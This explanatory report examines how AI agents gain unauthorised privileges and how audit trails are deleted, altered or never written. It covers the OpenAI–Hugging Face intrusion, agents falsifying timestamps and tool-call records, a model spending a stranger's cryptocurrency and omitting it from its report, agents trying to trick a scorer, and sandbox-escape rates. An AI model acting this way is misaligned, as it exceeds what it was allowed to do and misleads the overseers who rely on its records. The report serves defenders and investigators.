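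An agent created another administrator account on the package server at 16:48 UTC, nearly five hours after the monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, but removing the access was a separate task, and they did not delete the account until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours later.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's timeline gives creation times for only three administrator accounts, two of them from before the July rebuild, so it doesn't show when most of the 22 were created or how long they lasted.

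Besides removing accounts, OpenAI began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and added controls to stop anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers there. It first blocked research workloads from using Artifactory, then removed the program from that environment.

The case is strong evidence that agents can create lasting access that other agents can use. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary company agents behave, because these models were unusually persistent and ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An attacker's agent might not have those protections, and an agent that already has administrator rights wouldn't need to find a flaw.

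#### Changing permissions to falsify a timestamp

OpenAI found a smaller example in its training records, again with no attacker. An agent had to publish a post on a test social media site and set the post's update time to noon on 22 April 2025, but the site's interface offered no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser was running with root privileges, which give full control of the machine. It used them to give itself root access and then changed the time.

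The agent changed the permissions so that it could falsify the timestamp. Training rewarded it for succeeding, which can make similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing increased during one of the training runs for the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

### How often Claude models used outside credentials

Anthropic has measured a related behaviour, also without an attacker. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covered the November results:

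| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 did this about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. Only a limited group of organisations has access to Mythos, but the result matters beyond that group because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

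The figures count any model that reads a file outside its sandbox, even if it changes no permissions, so they don't measure how often models change access controls. But using a credential from elsewhere can be the step before a lasting change, as it was in the OpenAI case. The weakened sandbox also gave models openings that a well-built one would close, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often models do these things in normal use.

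Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a separate set of automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

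A model that suspects it is being tested could take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A later search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, so such incidents appear to be rare in Anthropic's records.

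### Limits on agents changing privileges

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that developers "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges" or passing permissions to others without approval. They also recommend "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". An expiry timer ends a permission at a set time, and a grant chain records who gave it to whom.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether an agent may ever raise its own privileges if the change is temporary and recorded. The stricter reading, that it may not, is safer because a compromised agent that makes itself an administrator for one hour can use that hour to create an account with no time limit. That account remains after the agent's temporary permission expires.

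OpenAI is applying a similar rule to networks. After the July incident, it began adding controls to stop test workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. A workload that finds a flaw in one service should then be unable to open a new path to the internet.

A ban on all permission changes would stop access-management agents from doing their job, which is to create accounts for new employees, reset passwords and remove people who leave. The agencies' general advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would rule out many of these agents, but a company that uses them anyway needs a narrower rule than a total ban.

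A rule against agents changing their own privileges would still allow most of this work, but it wouldn't stop the attack in the five-node example, where the procurement agent changed the contractor account's permissions, not its own. Two administrative agents could also obey the rule while widening each other's roles. The rule therefore has to cover what any identity can reach after a change, including through other accounts and agents.

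An organization can give the administrative agent a fixed list of accounts it can manage and roles it can assign. The list would leave out the agent's own account, other agents, administrators and any role that can change permissions. A person would have to approve any other change. In a hypothetical case where an agent handles 60 access requests a day and 54 involve only standard staff roles, a person would review the other six. An attacker could still use the agent to give someone a standard role, so those roles must not provide access to anything critical.

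The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high. Using several agents adds little protection if they all read the same malicious message or trust one another's answers. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could persuade it that creating a new administrator account was routine.

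The agencies recommend a trusted registry of agents and their keys to find changes that get through. Systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and staff regularly compare it with the agents that are running. A company could do the same for all accounts, which would expose an unexpected administrator like those on OpenAI's server. A registry would help less against a stolen signing key, because a forged token could carry a genuine administrator's name. Agents must also be unable to edit the registry, or a compromised agent could add its new account there too.

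## How audit trails are deleted, falsified or never written

When staff find an administrator account that nobody recognises, they check the audit trail to see who created it and when. That trail is usually made up of records that different programs keep in different places. An agent may be able to rewrite one record but have no access to another, so investigators can sometimes use the untouched record to work out what is missing from the altered one.

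### The records an action leaves

Suppose the procurement agent changes a vendor's bank details. This one edit can leave five records.

| Record | What it shows about the edit | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The email the agent read, the model's output, the tool request and the result | The scaffolding and the people who run it |
| Tool's log | The request that reached the contract tool and the tool's reply | The tool and whoever hosts it |
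| Operating system's log | The programs that ran on the agent's machine and the account they ran under | The operating system and the machine's administrators |
| Database or cloud provider's log | The record that changed, the time and the credential | The provider's own systems |
| Network records | The time of the connection, its two ends and the amount of data | Firewalls, other network equipment and the network's administrators |

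The transcript is probably the only record that contains the hidden instruction that caused the edit, but it is often the easiest record for the agent to reach. The agent can change transcripts if the scaffolding saves them in a folder that the agent's tools can edit. An agent with administrator rights on its machine can also change the operating system's log.

The database log is safer when an outside company runs the database, because customers can normally read the log but not edit it. A company that runs its own database doesn't get this separation automatically, and its database administrators may be able to change both the data and the log. Some of the five records may also not exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that tools may operate outside the part of the system an organisation monitors.

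### Deleted entries

The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches on a company's devices. The company gives it broad write access across the file system so that it can do this. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every device and, in the same message, to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

The insider is outside the privileged IT group and has no authority to delete the logs. But the operating system checks the agent's permissions rather than the insider's, and the agent can write to the folder that holds the logs. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The request also sounds harmless, since cleaning up logs could mean removing old files to free disk space.

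Firewall logs record connections to and from a device, so deleting them removes evidence of which outside machines the company's devices contacted. The insider's request may survive in the agent's transcript, and other firewalls on the network may have recorded some of the same connections. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Missing log entries can help auditors find the damage. Suppose an attacker makes the procurement agent remove the 40 false edits from its own log, but the database keeps a log that the agent cannot change. The agent's log then lists 1,800 edits and the database's log lists 1,840. The 40 edits that appear only in the database's log are the attacker's. At five minutes per check, an auditor could compare those 40 with the signed contracts in 3 hours and 20 minutes, instead of the 153 hours needed to check all 1,840.

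In August 2025, an attacker deleted some records of a data theft but left more useful ones behind. *Salesloft Breach Exploits OAuth Tokens for Salesforce Data Theft Campaign* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the attacker had stolen access tokens for Drift, a product that connects chat agents with the customer-management platform Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker then deleted the query jobs, which are records of the searches, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so the companies could still look for evidence of what the attacker had taken.

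### Altered entries

A log with an altered entry still has the right number of entries, but one of them shows the wrong time, account or command. The error appears only when someone compares the entry with another record of the same action. If the agent's log records a contract edit at 10:00 and the database's log records it at 02:00, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison does not show which, so investigators also have to find out who could write to each log.

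Agents have tried to change their own records without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their activity logs in internal tests, according to the Straits Times article *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, found that some OpenAI agents had falsified records of their tool calls, on a small scale and in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

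### Logging switched off

Many systems let an administrator turn logging off, for example to save on storage. The log then has no record of anything until someone turns logging back on. Usually the last entry before the gap records the change itself. The gap is obvious on a busy system, but people may overlook it if the agent runs only once a week.

Switching off one kind of record-keeping may leave others running. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, customers can disable the audit logs in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, and set policies that stop the system from keeping the text of conversations. But they cannot disable the collection of activity data.

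Sometimes a change is never logged. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests in August and September 2025 in which four kinds of administrative change left no entry in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These included turning off an agent's conversation log and removing the requirement to log in before using the agent. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to the public and turned off its conversation log without either change appearing in the audit log. Datadog does not report an attack that used this gap.

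Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it by early October, but in November Datadog found that two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the log. Microsoft worked on another fix, but Datadog still saw inconsistent logging when it published its findings in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

Customers can still check the affected period using sign-in logs and records of general activity in Copilot Studio. These can narrow the list of suspects by showing which users were working with agents at the time. But they don't show which settings those users changed, so a user who turned off the logging looks the same as one doing ordinary work.

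### Entries that expire or get lost in the volume

Most organisations delete old log entries to save money or protect privacy. Microsoft keeps audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days if the customer pays for them. If a company discovers an attack 200 days after it began, the entries for the first 20 days will be gone, and investigators cannot tell from the remaining log whether anything important happened during those days.

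If a log has a fixed size and overwrites its oldest entries when full, recording more data makes those entries disappear sooner. Suppose the procurement agent's log holds 30 days of ordinary activity. The company then starts recording the agent's reasoning as well, which triples the volume and leaves room for only ten days. By the end of a 12-day attack, the log has overwritten the entries for the first two days, even though nobody tampered with it.

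Entries that survive can still be hard to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that agents produce long chains of reasoning and large amounts of repetitive data, which makes useful information difficult to extract. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

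The text of conversations can be deleted sooner than the audit log. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. A company can set a policy to delete them after a day, although Microsoft's documentation says permanent deletion could then take up to 16 days. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends that deletion.

A hold on a user's mailbox does not cover Copilot's memories, the information it saves about the user for later conversations (davidrobbins, 2026, *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*). The user can delete a memory even while the company is preserving the rest of the mailbox. If an attacker had planted an instruction in that memory, the company could lose the best evidence of why the assistant misbehaved.

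Agents can also create records that soon disappear. The security firm Asymmetric Security analysed OpenAI agents that had gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites, The Straits Times reported. No attacker was directing the agents, and the incidents appear to have begun with harmless tasks such as collecting health statistics. The agents set up private accounts with a web analytics service, which hid their searches. They also used temporary email addresses, including one with an inbox that would delete itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not tell whether the agents meant to hide their activity. A temporary inbox is also convenient for signing up to a service, so its use alone is weak evidence of an intention to hide.

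### Actions that never reach the log

If a system never writes an entry, nobody can recover it or notice a gap in the log. Sometimes the entry is missing because logging is not enabled. Microsoft's ordinary business subscriptions, for example, do not include audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications, so customers have no such entries unless they enable them. In other cases, the customer has done everything correctly but the product fails to record what it should.

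A well-documented example involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, which reads documents to answer users' questions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record should show who used Copilot, when, in which program, and which files it accessed.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the log when he noticed that some of those files were missing from it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this happened when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it. An employee could have used this to read sensitive files without leaving the expected trace, but it could also happen by accident. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI incidents,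 notes that nobody had reported direct harm.

Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman describes the audit log as empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that Copilot could use a file without the audit event recording the file's name. If so, customers could still see that a person had used Copilot at a certain time, but not which files it had read.

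#### How Microsoft handled it

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July, Microsoft changed the report's status to show that it was trying to reproduce the problem. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, but the report's status was still the same. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish from 18 August.

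Korman asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE number, the identifier that public databases use for known vulnerabilities. Microsoft first answered that it assigned these only when customers had to act, and that this fix would install automatically. Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", so it did not qualify. Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to inform customers.

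Microsoft could have acted earlier. According to heise online, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity publicly described the problem in August 2024, almost a year before Korman found it.

Microsoft was right that customers did not need to install anything, but the fix applied only to new log entries. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had read patients' files would still have an incomplete record from before the fix, and might not know it without a notice. Korman's argument for telling customers is therefore stronger than Microsoft's argument for not telling them, even if nobody exploited the flaw.

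#### What customers could still know

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record now included the files Copilot had used.

Customers could search users' mailboxes for the prompts and responses from conversations before the fix. The audit log does not contain this text, as davidrobbins explains, but a summary in the mailbox might show which document Copilot had read. However, users or a retention policy may have deleted the messages. Microsoft warns that the messages visible in the app do not reliably show what the system has kept, so compliance staff have to search the mailbox itself.

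Copilot can open only files that the signed-in user has permission to read, so a company could list the files that each user might have read through it. That list could be very long, and it would not show which files were actually read. For the period before 18 August 2025, a file's absence from Copilot's audit records is not good evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it.

### True entries under a trusted name

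A log can record every action accurately and still mislead its reader. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker works through the agent, so each false contract edit appears under the agent's name. Each entry is correct, because the agent did make the edit, but it doesn't include the request that prompted the edit.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help, because it learns what each account normally does, and editing contracts is normal for this agent. The agencies warn that such software may miss an intruder using a trusted identity until something clearly abnormal happens.

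The companies in the Drift case had a similar problem because their logs recorded the stolen tokens' activity under the account that Drift normally used to connect to Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues advised them to look for unusual activity by that account and to search for particular network addresses and software names. Of the 20 addresses they published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A Tor address can show that someone other than Drift was using the account, but it does not identify that person.

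When several agents share a task, an organisation's logs can also be accurate without explaining what went wrong. The agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third makes the payment. Each agent's log covers only its own part. The third agent's log shows the payment, but the mistake may have come from the first agent's plan or from a document the second agent retrieved. Unless something such as a shared task number links the logs, investigators have to match them by time, which is difficult if the agents handle hundreds of tasks at once.

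### The agent's own account

People often ask an agent what it did, or read the summary it writes at the end of a task. The scaffolding records a transcript as the agent works, but the model composes its answer or summary afterwards and can leave things out or get them wrong. The Replit agent, for example, falsely stated that its user's data was unrecoverable.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because every sentence in an incomplete report may be true. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reported that an OpenAI model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not mention this in its report. No attacker was involved. A user who read only the model's report would have had no reason to ask about the wallet.

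An attacker who compromises an agent may control the agent's summary of what it did as well as the action itself. Most scenarios in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to control both. Asking the agent again what it did adds little, because the planted instruction may still be in its context or memory.

An agent can also answer honestly and still miss an attack. If someone steals its key and uses it from another machine, the agent has no record of those actions and may correctly report that it did nothing unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the stolen key were used to edit a database, the database's log would show edits missing from the agent's transcript.

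## What investigators and courts lose when the audit trail is gone

A company repairing the damage from an attack needs to know when the attack began, what it affected, who was behind it and whether it is over. The start date determines which backup is old enough to restore, and the list of affected records determines how much people have to check. The company also needs to know who or what made the changes so that it can cancel the right credentials. Until the attack is over, the attacker can alter a repaired record again.

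Losing the audit trail makes the other damage worse because each unanswered question makes the others harder to answer. If the company doesn't know when the attack began, it has to search a longer period for false records. More accounts were active during that longer period, so more come under suspicion. The company then has more trouble confirming that it has closed every account the attacker could use, and the attacker can use any it missed to create new false records.

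### Dating an attack and finding its source

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved no attacker, shows how far back an investigation may have to go. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, but the agents had reached the internet on 8 July and had first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June. OpenAI traces the earliest related activity to 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the same server. It failed but left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

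Without the records from May, the incident would have appeared to start on 26 June. Someone who then restored the server from a 1 June copy would probably have restored the agents' notes too.

Investigators also needed records from both companies to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it did not know which model had powered the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. If the agents had deleted the stored files, OpenAI would have had no credentials to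 compare.

Agents later regained administrator access with the stolen signing key, so they did not have to keep a hidden program running on the server, as OpenAI notes. A search for malicious software could therefore have found nothing while the agents could still get in. To learn whether such an attack is over, investigators need a record of which tokens the server accepted and when.

### The cost in review time

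In the running example, an attacker alters 40 of the procurement agent's 20,000 contract records over 12 days, while the agent makes 1,800 genuine edits. We assume each record takes ten minutes to review, twice as long as just comparing it with a signed copy, because the reviewer also has to trace the request behind the edit and correct any error.

| Evidence the company still has | Records to review | Time at ten minutes each |
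|---|---|---|
| Intact log | 40 | About 7 hours |
| Clean backup but no log | 1,840 | About 307 hours |
| Neither | 20,000 | About 3,333 hours |

With the log, investigators need to review only the edits that no purchase request explains. A backup shows them only which records have changed. Without either, they cannot tell which records were altered, so any record could be false.

One person working 40 hours a week would need about a day for the 40 records, almost eight weeks for the 1,840 and about 83 weeks for all 20,000. If the attacker still had access and kept altering records at the same rate, they would falsify about 180 more during those eight weeks.

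The figure of 307 hours also assumes that the company knows which backup is clean, and a log is often the best evidence of that. Without one, a careful company would choose an older backup and have more changes to review. If the backup dates from *d* days before the attack ended, and the genuine edits continue at 150 a day to different records, the review takes

(150*d* + 40) × 10 minutes = 25*d* + 6.7 hours

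Each extra day of uncertainty therefore adds 25 hours of review. A backup from 60 days before the end would require about 1,507 hours. After about 133 days, every record would have changed, so comparing the backup with the current data would no longer save any work.

The company would probably check bank details and the largest contracts first, so it could remove most of the financial risk well before it finished. But it could not assure a vendor or an auditor that the unchecked records were correct.

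### Five conditions for a defensible audit

A log can survive and still leave these questions open. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an agent's records must provide before an auditor can defend a conclusion about what it did. They write that conclusion as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action, *c* is the context in which it happened, *ν* is the verdict on whether it complied with a policy, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the protection against changes to the record. Each part has its own condition:

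- **Action recoverability:** the record includes the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it includes the surrounding stages, such as retries, approvals and handoffs to other agents.
- **Policy checkability:** it contains the information needed to decide whether the action broke a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor can trace the action back from the program that carried it out to the person or agent that started it.
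- **Evidence integrity:** an auditor can trust that nobody has altered the record.

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the record preserves for each of those actions. Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a contract edit: the time, the record number, the old value, the new value and the purchase request. If the procurement agent's log has an entry for all 1,840 edits but stores only the time and record number, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 2/5, or 40%. Nobody could use that log to restore an old value.

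Lifecycle coverage matters because the same action can be proper or improper depending on what came before it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or bypassed it.

The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, because a forged record can appear to satisfy them all. An organisation sets its own threshold for each measure and treats an agent's run as auditable if the record meets every threshold. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and acknowledge that they have not formally proved that five conditions are enough.

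#### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues also prove that a rule is undecidable if any field needed to check it is missing from all the log entries that could supply it. In that case, no one can tell from the record whether the agent complied. This follows because a decision requires those entries, taken together, to contain every needed field.

Suppose a company requires a finance manager to approve every change to a vendor's bank details. The agent's log records each change but not who approved it, and the approval tool keeps no log. The company can't check whether any of the changes followed the rule, and recording more changes in the same format wouldn't help. If the approval tool logged the manager's name, the company might then be able to check, because only one of the two logs needs to record who approved each change.

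The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition, which is stricter than ordinary practice. If the rule also limited payments to €10,000, a logged payment of €50,000 would break it no matter who had approved it. But the proposition points to a way of attacking a log. An attacker who could change the logging settings might remove only the approver field. The log would keep its usual length and have no gap in time, so the company might not notice until it tried to check the rule.

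### A payment that passes through three agents

Responsibility can be hard to establish even if every agent's log survives. In the agencies' scenario of a payment that goes wrong, the payment agent's log shows only the last step in a process that also involves a planning agent and a retrieval agent. Nian and colleagues call attribution complete only when the record leads back to whoever made the original request.

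Suppose the payment agent sends €8,000 to the wrong account. In the minute before, the planning agent issued five plans and the retrieval agent returned four documents. If no shared task number connects the logs, any of 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of plan and document could have led to the payment. Investigators can rule out some by reading the plans and documents, but if several concern the same vendor, more than one combination may remain.

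Each possible cause requires a different repair. If the plan was wrong, someone has to correct the planning agent's instructions. If the retrieved document contained a false account number, someone has to remove it before other agents read it. If an attacker stole the payment agent's key, the company has to cancel the key. A company that can't tell which of these happened may have to make all three repairs and suspend all three agents in the meantime.

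If the planning agent's log is missing too, investigators can't even list the possible plans. The loss can also make liability harder to assign, because the three agents may come from different suppliers, and each supplier could blame another's product while investigators and courts have no record to check the claim against.

Better logging within a single agent doesn't solve this. The logging tool that Nian and colleagues tested records which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the chain of requests that led to it. Sometimes there is no single chain, because a vague plan and a misleading document together caused the mistake. Investigators then need a record of which agents influenced which others.

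### How much other evidence survives

Few agents can reach all the records that an edit leaves, so the traces of an attack rarely all disappear. Investigators might therefore be able to cope with the loss of any one log. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July intrusion strongly supports this view, although no attacker was directing the agents involved, and hiding from Hugging Face's investigators was not their main aim.

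#### What Hugging Face reconstructed

The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox on another company's infrastructure and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of matching these logs to commands and comparing them with records from its own platform. It recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

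The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their data and split it into pieces. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Hugging Face found the rest in the same logs after working out the agents' encryption key. An investigator who relied on a text search would have replaced too few credentials.

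Hugging Face used AI for much of the analysis. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) shows that text planted in evidence can also mislead AI tools used in forensics.

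The company's own logs also helped it narrow the list of possible damage. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found its controls had refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, but agents had still read one object containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database and no sign that the machines it examined had written to the database. Dubach warns that data may still have left by another route, even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no large extraction.

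#### What it could not establish

The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face recovered. It retrieved only some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox and deciphered most, but not all, of their encrypted data. The total number of actions is unknown, so nobody can calculate what percentage was recovered.

The recovered actions were also a poor guide to who was acting and why. Hugging Face wrote about "the agent" and concluded that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many already believed their tasks were impossible, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face had correctly inferred that the agents were trying to cheat, but the number of agents and their more specific aim became clear only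 from transcripts that OpenAI held.

Outsiders had even less evidence. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. The company's researchers retrieved 510 of the 544 objects they listed (94%), but the uploads cover only eight hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Many of the files were encrypted, and the researchers could not explain a change to a container image, the package from which a system starts a program. The files also did not show how the agents first got into Hugging Face.

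HiddenLayer noticed that the intruder kept repeating work, and described a capable actor with limited memory and no coherent strategy. It listed several models running in parallel as one possible explanation. The files alone were not enough to confirm this, but the transcripts show that hundreds of agents were working at once and that some were assigning tasks to others.

#### Missing pieces in a much larger record

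Wijk and colleagues had far better evidence than most investigators could expect: about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and help from OpenAI's researchers. Even so, most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' containers had restarted. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They tested their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

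To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board's contents, but could not rule it out. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the cluster where it was running.

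The investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. A small company would struggle to pay for a similar one. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's warning that AI agents sharply increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret.

#### Experiments with missing logs

Nian and colleagues also tested whether text alone can be used to identify the agent that produced it, using a method called implicit execution tracing. As each agent writes, the method uses a secret key to slightly shift the agent's choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern that serves as a kind of watermark. An auditor with the keys can later check a finished document for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote each part.

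The experiments used groups of four to six agents. Across the different ways of organising a group, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent's identity from the text, attribution fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the baseline methods.

The method clearly did better than the alternatives, but it was still wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It could therefore give investigators a lead but not prove responsibility. It also works only if someone set up the watermark before the incident. The experiments removed or scrambled information but didn't try to defeat the watermark, which a real attacker might do. Nian and colleagues tested their own method and acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case.

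The method would help less with the damage in the procurement example. A false account number is too short to carry much of a statistical pattern, and a deletion produces no document to analyze. As the paper points out, no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace. An investigator can sign a surviving log to protect it from then on, but the signature doesn't prove that the log was genuine when it was signed.

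Other evidence often survives, but how useful it is depends on where it is and how quickly someone collects it. Hugging Face had its own platform logs and reached the agents' base while some of the agents' logs were still there. A company would be in a much weaker position if its only detailed record were on the same machine as the compromised agent.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep these records. Its main logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, so they probably wouldn't cover a procurement agent that only edits supplier contracts.

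Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that keeps logs for only six months could comply and still lose the earliest records of an attack it discovers late.

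These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until the relevant date, a company whose agent deletes its logs does not breach these three articles, although other laws or its contracts may require it to keep the records.

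Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the log to be stored where the agent can't erase it, so a system could have all the required logging functions and still let a compromised agent delete the log. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, and a regulator might use that requirement to object to such a design.

### Reporting a breach without knowing its size

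Companies may have to report an incident before they understand it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach includes the accidental or unlawful destruction or alteration of personal data, so such damage counts whether the agent was compromised or made a mistake. The company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice should give the approximate number of people and records affected, if possible.

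Suppose the procurement agent's contracts are with self-employed traders, whose bank details are personal data. With an intact log, the company can report that 40 records were altered. With neither a log nor a clean backup, it can report only that up to 20,000 could have been. It may then send the traders a warning that is unnecessary for nearly all of them.

The GDPR lets companies provide the information in stages, and Hugging Face's public statements also came in stages. On 16 July it said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners, and on 27 July it published the detailed reconstruction. Three days later it corrected what it had said about the other organisations involved. Dubach argues that dated corrections like this are a good sign, because readers can see what changed and when.

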